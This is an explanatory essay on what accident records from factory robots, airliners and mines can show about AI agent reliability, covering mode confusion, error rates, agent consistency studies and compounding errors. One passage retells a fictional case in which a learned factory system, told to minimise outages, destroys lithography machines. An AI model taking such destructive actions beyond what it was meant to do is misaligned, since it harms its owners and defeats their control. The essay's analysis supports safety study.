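# What the industrial automation accident record can and cannot tell us about capable AI agents

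## What is the industrial automation accident record, and what pattern is it said to show?

Industrial automation is the use of machines, controllers and software to do work that people would otherwise do, or steer, by hand. Examples range from a thermostat that switches a boiler on and off to autopilots, welding robots and driverless mine trucks. Factories, airlines, mines and space agencies have run such equipment for decades, and some of it has injured and killed people. The accident record consists of published reports of accidents, incidents and near misses involving automated machinery, along with any available figures on how much the machinery was running.

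An AI agent is a system built on a learned model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, using software tools or machines, to reach a goal. One example is a travel assistant that compares flights, fills in the forms and pays. Agents have a much shorter history than robots or autopilots, so people who want to know how agents will fail have lately turned to the record of the older machines. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation*, for instance, applies a 1983 argument about industrial control rooms to offices where a person watches agents do the work.

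Adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it for traffic ahead, can illustrate the remaining terms. The driver is the supervisor, the person responsible for watching an automated system and stepping in. In a plant the supervisor's job is wider. *Software and Computers* (2011), from the International Labour Organization's safety handbook, the ILO Encyclopaedia, lists planning, devising procedures, monitoring, "teaching" the system, intervening and learning from the results. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened, which here is the kilometres driven with the system on. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over other evidence, or to miss what the automation fails to flag, as when a driver follows the navigation voice past a road-closed sign. Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about which state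 the automation is in, and so about what it will do next. An example is a driver who taps the brake, switches the cruise control off without noticing and then waits for the car to slow by itself. If that car hits the van in front, the accident is an interaction failure, meaning that it arose from how people and machines acted on one another, with no single part broken.

### Who keeps the record, and what gets into it

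No single office keeps the industrial automation accident record. Labour inspectorates collect injury reports from employers, statistics agencies count deaths, and state insurers hold compensation claims. Aviation and mine regulators keep files for their own industries, and accident investigators write detailed reports on single cases. Manufacturers hold their own fault data, much of it private. As early as 1983, Bainbridge remarked in *Ironies of Automation* that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them because the figures are hard to interpret.

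Accident collections differ in which events they record. The ILO Encyclopaedia separates an accident, which causes injury, damage or loss, from a damage incident, which harms only equipment or material, and from a near accident, in which people narrowly escape harm. Most official collections record only events much more serious than a near accident. The US Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics runs with the states, counts deaths from traumatic injury at work and usually requires two documents to confirm each one. The severe injury reports of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) come from employers and cover amputations, lost eyes and inpatient hospital stays. They include 32 of 54 states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, a study that draws on the same reports. Ohio's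 state insurer records claims, most of them for minor treatment. A worker who jumps clear of a robot arm unhurt will normally appear in none of these three collections.

*Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), a warning to employers from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), describes a typical accident. On July 21, 1984, a 34-year-old operator of an automated die-casting system walked into the working range of a running robot, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor. The robot pinned him against a steel safety pole, his heart and breathing stopped, and he died. He had fifteen years' experience in die-casting and had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks before.

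### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known account of why automation might produce accidents like that. Her short paper is about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from flight decks. Its argument has three steps.

A designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable automates the routine work he can specify and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", whether or not people do them well. Those tasks are usually monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

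The operator is therefore left with the rare, hard cases. When manual control is needed, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the operator has to take unusual actions and needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Automatic control can make matters worse by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the trend until nobody can correct it.

Operators who mostly monitor an automated process lose skill and attention. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be a novice. Knowledge of the plant also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. An operator who must take over in a hurry lacks a current picture of the process as well. Bainbridge notes that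 manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. She also cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

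She also describes a problem that better training would not fix. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more variables, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

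Bainbridge reasons from what psychologists knew about skill, memory and attention, and she presents no accident counts. Her conclusion is also conditional. Where shutting a process down is simple and cheap, she recommends doing it automatically, and operators' loss of skill then matters far less. The problem is worst where the process cannot stop, as with an aircraft in flight, and where failures are too rare to give operators the daily practice they would get in a plant with frequent alarms. Strauch (2018), in *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, traces the ironies to the more general premise that any system can fail, since removing operators does not remove human error. Bainbridge had made the same point about designers, whose mistakes remain in the system after the operator is removed.

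### The pattern in three claims

Bainbridge did not make a statistical forecast, but readers of the record commonly draw one from reasoning like hers. It contains three separate claims:

- **Rarer.** Automation lowers the number of accidents per unit of exposure.
- **Graver.** The accidents that remain do more harm on average.
- **More interaction.** A larger share of the remaining accidents are interaction failures.

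Any one of these three claims could be true without the others, though people tend to state them together, and each needs different data. Showing that accidents became rarer requires a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, both before and after automation. Showing that they became more severe requires data on mild accidents as well as severe ones. Showing that more of them involved interaction requires causes that were coded the same way over the whole period.

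The claim that accidents become "graver" is especially easy to misread. Suppose a plant has 100 injuries a year, 5 of them severe, and automation cuts the total to 20 while the 5 severe ones remain. The severe share has risen from 5% to 25%, but nobody is in more danger than before. Whether the three claims hold up in aviation, mining and other industries is a larger question, and factory robots are a detailed example of the evidence.

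### What the factory-robot studies found

The most complete count of deaths is in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), which found 41 over 26 years. US injury codes have no category for robots, so Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched the narrative text of the fatal-injury census for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each hit to confirm that a robot had played a part. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths (83%). In 32 cases (78%), the narrative described a robot striking or pressing on the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, and where the text named the kind of maintenance, it was mostly clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The 1984 die-casting death, which predates the study period, was similar in that the operator went in without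 first cutting the power or locking the system out.

This is a physical version of the situation Bainbridge described. The robot does the repetitive job, and a person goes in when the job stops being repetitive. The share of Layne's cases whose narratives mentioned maintenance rose from 42% in the first thirteen years to 73% in the second thirteen. That seems to support "more interaction", but the rise may reflect fuller reporting, because the census gave its narratives more space from 2011. The share that named the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%, presumably because the narratives became more detailed. Layne treats his maintenance figures as lower bounds and believes that his keyword list missed some deaths.

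Nonfatal injuries show a similar pattern. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these, with 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. The paper looks for patterns in the tasks and triggers described in the accident narratives, and calls for more structured and detailed narratives. Because the reports include only severe injuries, the data cannot show whether robot accidents are more serious than others.

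*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers a larger set of 369 South Korean accidents from 2009 to 2019, drawn from labour-ministry statistics and national safety agency reports. In 52% of them the robot caught, jammed or crushed part of the worker's body, and 36% were collisions. Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents. Another 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but during what Lee, Shin and Lim call abnormal jobs: removing a foreign object without properly stopping the machine, checking the products, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. The other 11% happened during installation and preparation. Hardly any of the accidents, then, happened during ordinary production, with the robot working and people standing clear.

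Lee and colleagues classify 237 of the 369 accidents as "unsafe behavior", including 148 in which people entered dangerous places or touched dangerous parts. They attribute the behaviour to haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines, but that explanation is largely conjecture. The classification also depends on the analyst's judgment. An accident in which a worker reaches past a live arm to free a jammed part could as easily count as an interaction failure, and an analyst who preferred that category would get a very different table from the same events. The paper places the year with the fewest accidents in 2007, before its own period begins, and doesn't report how many robots were in use or how many hours were worked.

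*Identifying human robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* used network analysis to group 303 accident reports into seven types. Over 60% of the reports fell into one type, unexpected activation. In many of these cases the person presumably mistook a waiting machine for a stopped one, which would be a clear example of mode confusion.

If people get hurt mainly when they go in to fix the machine, automation should shift injuries from one group of workers to another. Karwowski and colleagues (1988) reported such a shift at a manufacturing facility, where automation reduced injuries from handling materials but increased certain types of injury among maintenance staff. Dempsey, Kocher and colleagues (2018), in *Emerging Ergonomics Issues and Opportunities in Mining*, cite the result as an instance of Bainbridge's ironies, in a single sentence without numbers. The result comes from one facility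 nearly four decades ago, but it compares two kinds of work in the same place, which the large national counts cannot do. A manager who looked only at the handling injuries would have thought the automation was a clear success.

Of the three claims, "rarer" is the hardest to check with this evidence. The deaths in Layne's data stayed level, at seven to nine in each five-year period, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Layne does not calculate a death rate because the installation figures are global and measure new machines each year, not the number of Americans working beside robots.

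The newest and largest study, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), also lacks reliable employee counts. Three reviewers read 2,399 candidate claims and kept 1,076, of which about 85% involved only medical care or at most a week off work. Claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and the researchers suggest that new robot safety standards may have helped. A shrinking insured workforce would also reduce claims, and without employee counts they could not rule this out. The data also omit many very large employers, which insure themselves. The mix of claims is more informative than the total. Claims with eight or more days off work fell by 61% and minor ones by 48%, so the remaining injuries became, if anything, slightly milder, contrary to the claim that accidents become graver. Still, six workers with permanent total disability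 accounted for about half of the $8.3 million in costs.

Accident rates for robots are scarce and old. The ILO Encyclopaedia, in an article whose statistics date from the 1990s or earlier, gives a Swedish estimate of one serious accident per 45 robot-years, slightly worse than the one per 50 machine-years for industrial presses. It also reports a Japanese survey of 190 factories with 4,341 working robots, which found 37 unsafe acts that led to near accidents, 9 injury accidents and 2 deaths. The Swedish figure accounts for exposure, but it compares robots with presses. Showing that automation made accidents rarer would require comparing robots with the people who used to do their jobs.

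## Does the record really show accidents becoming rarer, graver and more about interaction?

Researchers cannot show that factory robot accidents became rarer, because they have no count of the hours the robots worked. Airlines count their flights, so aviation allows a much better test of all three claims. Large mining companies publish deaths and injuries relative to hours worked, which helps test whether accidents became graver.

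### Rarer

Airbus sorts Western-built jet airliners into four generations by cockpit technology. In its *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, the fatal accident rate falls with each generation.

| Generation | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights (ten-year average) | Decade ending in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 | early 1980s |
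| Second, from 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | late 2000s |
| Third, from 1980 | Electronic displays and a flight management system, a computer that stores the route and guides the aircraft along it | 0.14 | 2025 |
| Fourth, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls with flight-envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's control movements go to computers, which move the wing and tail surfaces. Envelope protection is software that keeps the aircraft within set limits, so a pilot who pulls back too hard does not stall it.

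Automation cannot explain the whole sixty-fold fall. The first two rates come from earlier decades, and Airbus itself attributes a notable part of the improvement to regulation, safety culture and training. The US record also suggests that other factors mattered. In 1998 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry body, set out to cut the fatality rate of US commercial flying by 80%, and by 2007 it reported a cut of 83%. Airlines keep their jets for decades, so new aircraft can hardly explain a fall that large in nine years. But regulators also made terrain warning systems compulsory around then, so automation probably contributed.

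The third and fourth generations make a fairer comparison because both flew in the ten years to 2025. The gap between them is a little over three to one, but some of it may reflect who flies the aircraft. The *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports 7.86 accidents per million flights for African airlines in 2025 and 0.16 for North Asian airlines. If the safest airlines also tend to buy the newest jets, part of the gap is due to the airlines rather than the aircraft.

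Airbus has a commercial interest in the answer, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It also leaves out a fourth-generation Boeing 787 that crashed after take-off in India in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators have not yet classified the cause. Including it would barely change the fatal accident rate, which counts a crash that kills one person the same as a crash that kills 260.

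The general trend doesn't depend on Airbus. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives IATA's five-year averages for airlines, which improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights a decade ago to one per 5.6 million now. Airliner accidents have become rarer, but how much of the improvement automation caused is much less certain.

### More about interaction

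Much of the evidence on interaction comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), which a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and academics prepared for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The group read the investigators' reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, all later than a 1996 FAA study of the same subject, and recorded the factors that contributed to each. It found manual handling errors in over 60% of the accidents and mode selection errors, in which the crew chose the wrong autopilot mode, in 27%. In more than half, the pilots were "out of the control loop" and so not ready to take over, and in about a quarter they were overconfident in the automation.

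The group cites a crash that followed a mode error. In October 2004 the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines regional jet climbed with the autopilot in vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb even if that slows the aircraft. US investigators concluded that this misuse of automation let the jet reach 41,000 feet with critically low energy. It crashed at Jefferson City, Missouri.

In the group's accidents, manual handling errors, which may look like ordinary bad flying, tended to occur alongside difficult transitions from automatic to manual control and automation whose behaviour was not apparent to the pilots. Some crews failed to fly the aircraft properly because they had not noticed that the autopilot had disconnected. Bainbridge predicted this kind of trouble when she wrote about operators who must suddenly take over.

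None of this shows that interaction failures have increased. The 27% is seven of 26 accidents, which the group chose because they concerned how crews manage an aircraft's flight path. An accident caused by a cargo fire, for example, would not have qualified. The group warns that its percentages do not represent how often these factors occur in all accidents, and it doesn't compare them with equivalent figures from an earlier period. The 1996 study found that pilots often lost track of autopilot modes, and the 2013 group found that they still did.

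Even if interaction failures made up a rising share of accidents, that would be weak evidence of a new danger. Suppose a fleet of machines has 90 routine accidents and 10 interaction failures per million hours, and automation then removes 80% of the routine accidents but no interaction failures. That leaves 18 routine accidents, so the share of interaction failures rises from 10% to 36% (10 of 28), although they happen as often as before.

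| Accidents per million hours | Routine | Interaction | Total | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Routine accidents fall by 80% | 18 | 10 | 28 | 36% |
| Routine accidents fall by 80%, interaction failures halve | 18 | 5 | 23 | 22% |
| Routine accidents unchanged, interaction failures double | 90 | 20 | 110 | 18% |

The interaction share rises whenever interaction failures fall by a smaller proportion than routine accidents do. In the third row people are safer from both kinds of accident, yet the share doubles. In the last row interaction has become twice as dangerous, yet the share is half that in the second row, where nothing got worse. A safety manager can use the share to decide where to spend the next budget, but needs a rate to tell whether a danger has grown.

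Even if the rate of interaction failures stayed constant, the 10 before automation and the 10 after it may be of different kinds. Pilots could not confuse autopilot modes before autopilots had modes, so automation may have removed some old interaction failures and replaced them with new ones. An analyst would have to count each kind separately to find out.

Aviation's nearest equivalent to such a rate covers loss of control in flight, a common result of badly mishandling an aircraft. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, flight-envelope protection helped make the rate of fatal accidents of this kind 91% lower in the fourth generation of aircraft than in the third. The fourth generation had flown more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, with no fatal loss of control in the last ten years. This further layer of automation seems to have guarded against the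 handling errors that the working group found so often, whereas the rate should have risen if each layer simply produced more deaths from interaction.

The same reservations about the manufacturer and the airlines apply to the 91% figure, along with two more. First, it averages over each generation's whole service life, so the third generation's figure includes the 1980s. Second, loss of control describes what happened to the aircraft, whatever the reason. An interaction failure can also end as a runway overrun, as it did at Chicago Midway in 2005, when a Southwest Airlines crew did not fully know the assumptions behind the landing distance their onboard laptop calculated. Fatal runway excursions fell by only 60% between the same two generations, but that is still no sign of a rising rate. Interaction failures are common among the remaining accidents, which is a reason to study them, but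 the aviation evidence doesn't show that they happen more often than they used to.

### Graver

IATA's *Executive Summary* of its 2025 safety report makes almost the same claim about severity, saying that risk is "increasingly concentrated in rare but consequential incidents". The year's figures seem to support this. Airlines had 51 accidents, three fewer than in 2024, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. Two of the eight fatal accidents, the Air India crash and the collision of a PSA Airlines jet with a military helicopter near Washington, accounted for 77% of those deaths.

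The eight fatal accidents killed an average of 49 people on board. Without the Air India crash, the average for the other seven is 22. That one crash more than doubled the measure of severity, and its death toll depended on things like how many people had booked the flight.

The number of fatal accidents also varies widely from year to year. Airlines have averaged six a year since 2021. If accidents happen independently at that rate, chance alone will produce between two and eleven in about 95% of years. IATA recorded one in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025. Fatality risk, IATA's measure of the danger to people on board, has ranged from 0.03 to 0.22 per million flights since 2016. It fell 86% from 2021 to 2023, then rose more than fivefold from 2023 to 2025, so the trend an analyst reports depends on which years they compare.

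Longer averages are steadier, and they don't support "graver". Between the five years to 2016 and the five years to 2025, IATA's rate of all accidents fell by 36%. Over roughly the same time, the rate of fatal accidents fell by 38% and fatality risk by 43%. If the remaining accidents had become more severe, the fatal accident rate should have fallen by less than the overall rate. IATA has changed its definition of an accident twice since 2022 and revised its earlier figures, so the small differences between these percentages aren't meaningful and can't show a worsening.

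Mining seems at first to fit the claim better. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM) collects figures from its members, now 26 large companies. Their rate of recordable injuries fell from 5.07 per million hours worked in 2012 to a record low of 2.21 in 2025, according to CIM Magazine's *ICMM highlights the need to strengthen critical controls*. But deaths have generally risen since 2021. There were 39 in 2025, a third of them in two events: a rock fall in Chile that killed six people and a sudden inrush in Indonesia that killed seven. Each of the other 26 deaths happened in a separate incident. Mining Weekly's *ICMM calls for further action as fatalities among members remain relatively high* (2026) adds that the number of fatal incidents fell by 24% in a year, though deaths fell only from 43 to 39. The two largest events also accounted for more of the deaths than in the previous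 year.

Rare disasters can also determine longer-term trends in mining deaths. *Mining industry fatality statistics* (Hopkins, 2023) examines ICMM's claim that deaths among its members trended downwards from 2012 to 2022. The claim leaves out 2019, when a dam holding mine waste collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people, 250 of them workers. With that year included, members had 360 deaths in the first five years and 459 in the last five. Without the 250 workers, the second figure would be 209, so whether deaths rose or fell depends on whether that one collapse is counted. Hopkins finds both answers unsatisfactory and argues that companies should analyse catastrophes separately, because a trend line that leaves them out encourages complacency about waste dams.

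A more basic problem with using the mining figures as evidence about automation is that ICMM's totals don't separate automated mines from others. The record of driverless trucks is separate evidence. Brumadinho was a dam failure, and the two disasters of 2025 were a rock fall and an inrush. If deaths cluster in a few terrible events even where automation plays no obvious part, the clustering is not a sign of automation.

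National totals also vary from year to year. South African mines had a record low of 41 deaths in 2025, but Daily Maverick's *Surge in SA mining fatalities in 2026 deeply concerning, says Mantashe* (2026) puts the total for 2026 at 52 by early October. Two of the year's fatal accidents involved underground locomotives with sensors that should have prevented the accidents. That is a reason to investigate the sensors, but two accidents cannot establish a trend.

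### Deaths and causes that the figures miss

Every rate above divides a count of accidents by a measure of exposure, and both numbers are incomplete. IATA counts flights and ICMM counts hours worked, but neither separates the time that automation was in control from the time that people were, so these figures can't show how often pilots choose the wrong mode per hour of autopilot use. The working group came closest to measuring this, with data from 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers rode in the cockpit. It also read 734 incident reports from pilots and air traffic staff, but they chose what to report, so the reports can't show how often something happens.

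The mining totals leave out some deaths. In 2015 another waste dam in Brazil, at Samarco, failed and killed 19 people. Hopkins points out that none of them appears in ICMM's figures, because Samarco was not a member, although BHP, the mining company that owned half of it, was. ICMM also leaves out the 20 residents who died downstream of Brumadinho, because it counts only workers. By one estimate, 90% of the world's miners work in tiny informal mines, and nobody knows how many of them die.

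Causes are harder to record than deaths. According to AVweb, investigators completed only 63% of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023 in line with international requirements. IATA puts a growing number of cases in a residual category because they have no final report. The working group found that investigation agencies around the world emphasise different topics, and that their methods are not designed to diagnose interactions between parts of the system. Interaction failures are therefore probably more common than old reports suggest.

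The trend has the opposite bias, because investigators learned over time to look for interaction failures. Airbus dates the industry's attention to human factors from the 1970s and to organisational factors from the 1990s. An investigator who had never heard of mode confusion could not have named it as a cause, so the recorded share of interaction failures would have grown even if cockpits had stayed the same.

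An analyst's framework also affects which cause they record. ICMM organises its safety work around critical controls, the few measures that should prevent a fatal event, and it attributes 19 of 26 fatal incidents in 2025 mainly to poor execution of a control. An analyst who asked why crews found those controls hard to carry out might have attributed many of the 19 to design. The "unsafe behavior" label in the South Korean robot study has the same problem.

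Accident files also contain the cases where people failed to recover from a malfunction but almost none where they succeeded. In the audits of ordinary flights that the working group drew on, observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights, and the group notes that most equipment malfunctions do not lead to an accident or incident.

Severe accidents are scarce, so Hopkins suggests counting their precursors instead. Air traffic controllers already track every case in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, because such cases are far more frequent than collisions. Waste dams have perhaps two to five major failures a year worldwide but about 35 minor ones, enough to reveal a trend. The right precursor is hard to choose, however. In the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's sample, equipment malfunctions occurred in over half of the major incidents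 but only 15% of the accidents, since the incidents were largely cases in which pilots had coped. An airline that used those incidents to predict accidents would have spent its money on faulty equipment, when the accidents more often involved crews who mishandled the aircraft.

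## How does a learned, general agent differ from the machines in the record?

Most machines in the accident record are deterministic and narrow, and AI agents are much less so. A deterministic machine gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. A narrow machine does one kind of work inside an operating envelope, the set of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. Both properties influenced how accidents happened and how engineers prevented later ones.

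### Faults that repeat

The Boeing 737 MAX carried software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. False readings from the sensor triggered the software on two airliners, and both crashed. A deterministic fault is dangerous because every copy of the machine has it, but engineers can reproduce it, trace it to particular instructions, change them and check that the fault is gone.

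Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who specialise in software for critical systems, call the crashes typical, if extreme, in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check software against its safety requirements, and that the mistakes were in the requirements themselves. In these crashes, the requirements did not deal with the failure of a single sensor. The paper doesn't list the accidents behind this claim, but it fits the cockpit evidence, since the autopilots whose modes confused so many crews were usually working as designed.

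A complicated deterministic machine can surprise its users, and a pilot may find it as erratic as an AI agent. To that extent, the two differ in degree. The difference is clearer after an accident, when an investigator can give the autopilot the recorded inputs and watch it do the same thing again.

A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules that programmers wrote. This makes its mistakes harder to repair, even when a developer can reproduce them exactly, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Further training may remove a mistake, but it adjusts numbers that also affect the rest of the model's behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers verify critical software largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible for learned behaviour.

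### Limits that engineers can write down

A factory robot can strike people only within reach of its arm, so a plant can put a fence around it. The man who died at the die-casting machine in 1984 had walked into that space, as had many of the workers in the South Korean accidents. Since safety engineers knew where the danger was, they knew where to put an interlock, a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate.

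Monitoring can take the place of physical limits. A nuclear plant's protection system monitors a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and keeps the reactor within set bounds without a detailed model of its core. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of simple, separate checker a guard.

Engineers also need the envelope to calculate reliability, the probability that a system works without failure for a set time under set conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) explains why this calculation doesn't yet transfer to agents. The calculation requires a clear definition of failure, but an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. It requires a known mix of demands, but an agent may meet any web page, tool or instruction. It also requires stable operating conditions, but the software and data around an agent keep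 changing.

### Why the same request gives different results

An agent's language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can usually adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same text every time.

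In practice, a model often doesn't give the same output for the same input, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.04 to 100 and then subtracts 100, it gets 0, because 100.04 rounds to 100. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.04. The chips that run large models may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and a server's workload affects how it groups requests. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the new choice.

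A provider could in principle fix the order of the sums so that the same input always gave the same output, but the agent still wouldn't be predictable in daily use because it almost never receives the same input twice. Its input consists of the instruction, the conversation so far and any files, web pages or tool results it has read. An autopilot has one way to accept a target altitude of 30,000 feet, whereas a traveller can ask an agent for a morning flight in hundreds of ways. Rabanser and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that books correctly for "Friday morning" but gets the date wrong for "Friday AM".

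Random variation also makes faults harder for testers to find. If an agent makes a certain mistake in one run out of 200, testers have a 78% chance of not seeing it in 50 trials.

### Open-ended work

Users can also change what an agent can do, for example by connecting an assistant to email, then to a calendar, then to a payment card. Ten optional tools allow 1,023 combinations of one or more, and no developer will have tested them all. The tools change too, as companies move databases or alter the format of their software's replies.

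The agent's goal may be equally open-ended. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes a fictional chip factory whose managers replace software that followed specific commands, such as speeding up one conveyor belt if a backlog formed, with a learned system that accepts broad goals. They tell it to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line, and it sends commands that destroy the factory's lithography machines, presumably because the packaging line has no unplanned outages if it has nothing to package. The story predates today's language-model agents, which would probably infer that the owners want to keep their machines. But an agent still has to fill in whatever an instruction omits, and it may do so differently on different runs.

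An operator can make an agent narrower by giving it fewer tools and putting a guard around it, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for learned components. Self-driving cars are an intermediate case, because their software is learned but they only have to drive. Experiments give some idea of how much it helps to make an agent narrower.

### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which require an agent to search the web, run code and read files. The second came from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service desk where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds under written rules. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. They ran every task five times, with the temperature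 at zero wherever the model allowed it.

They scored each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Two agents that are both right 60% of the time can therefore have very different scores. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, and its owner can limit it to the tasks it solves, which is a kind of operating envelope. An agent that solves every task three times in five scores 0.04, and its owner can't prevent failures by choosing which tasks to give it.

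Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence, improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and tiny ones on GAIA.

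The researchers also had a language model reword each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that a misread request at a service desk still leads to one of a few valid actions, while on the open web it can start a completely different search. This is some evidence that a narrow job makes an agent more dependable, though the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways and 26 tasks is a small sample.

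The results depend on the software that connected the models to their tools, since the team tried only one version for each set of tasks. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The consistency score does not measure how well an agent performs, because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score.

An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so consistency would stop being a separate concern if accuracy were high enough. *New Paper*, a plain-language summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan of an earlier version of the study, argues that unsupervised, high-stakes work would require an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for this to happen. They acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect slower progress because they think going from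 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their experiments don't test that forecast.

### Erratic and systematic errors

Repeated runs can also show what kind of errors an agent makes. If the correct answer to a question is A, a model that answers B every time has a systematic error, which statisticians call bias, while a model that answers B, then D, then A has an erratic error, called variance. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the total error into these two parts (error = bias² + variance) and calculated the share due to variance. They generally used at least 30 answers to each question from models including Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The questions covered science and safety, and in a separate set of tasks the models had to repair real software.

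A larger share of the models' error was erratic when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task. Runs longer than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much more erratic. Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less erratic on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy.

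The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On hard questions, the erratic share of their errors rose because systematic errors fell faster than erratic ones. As with the interaction share of air accidents, a rising share doesn't mean a rising rate. The study used tasks with a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues warn that systematic errors could dominate where developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal.

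"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents", meaning unpredictable misbehaviour, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The comparison with industry is loose, because the robots and autopilots in the accident record mostly behaved as programmed. Their designers had usually failed to foresee the situation or what a person would do.

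### Fifty steps in a row

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing 50 steps is about 61% (0.99^50), and its chance of completing 200 is about 13%.

If the agent catches and repairs half of its errors, only 0.5% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises to 78%. The table also gives the task lengths the agent would complete 50% and 80% of the time.

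| Errors repaired | Success over 50 steps | Success over 200 steps | Length for 50% success | Length for 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 13% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| Half | 78% | 37% | 138 steps | 45 steps |
| 90% | 95% | 82% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

The last two columns resemble the time horizons that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses to compare agents. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. In the simple calculation, the 80% length is always about a third of the 50% length, so the 50% length greatly overstates how much work someone could leave to an agent unsupervised. Even at the 80% length, one task in five fails. To complete 50 steps 99.9% of the time, an agent could leave only one error unrepaired in every 50,000 steps.

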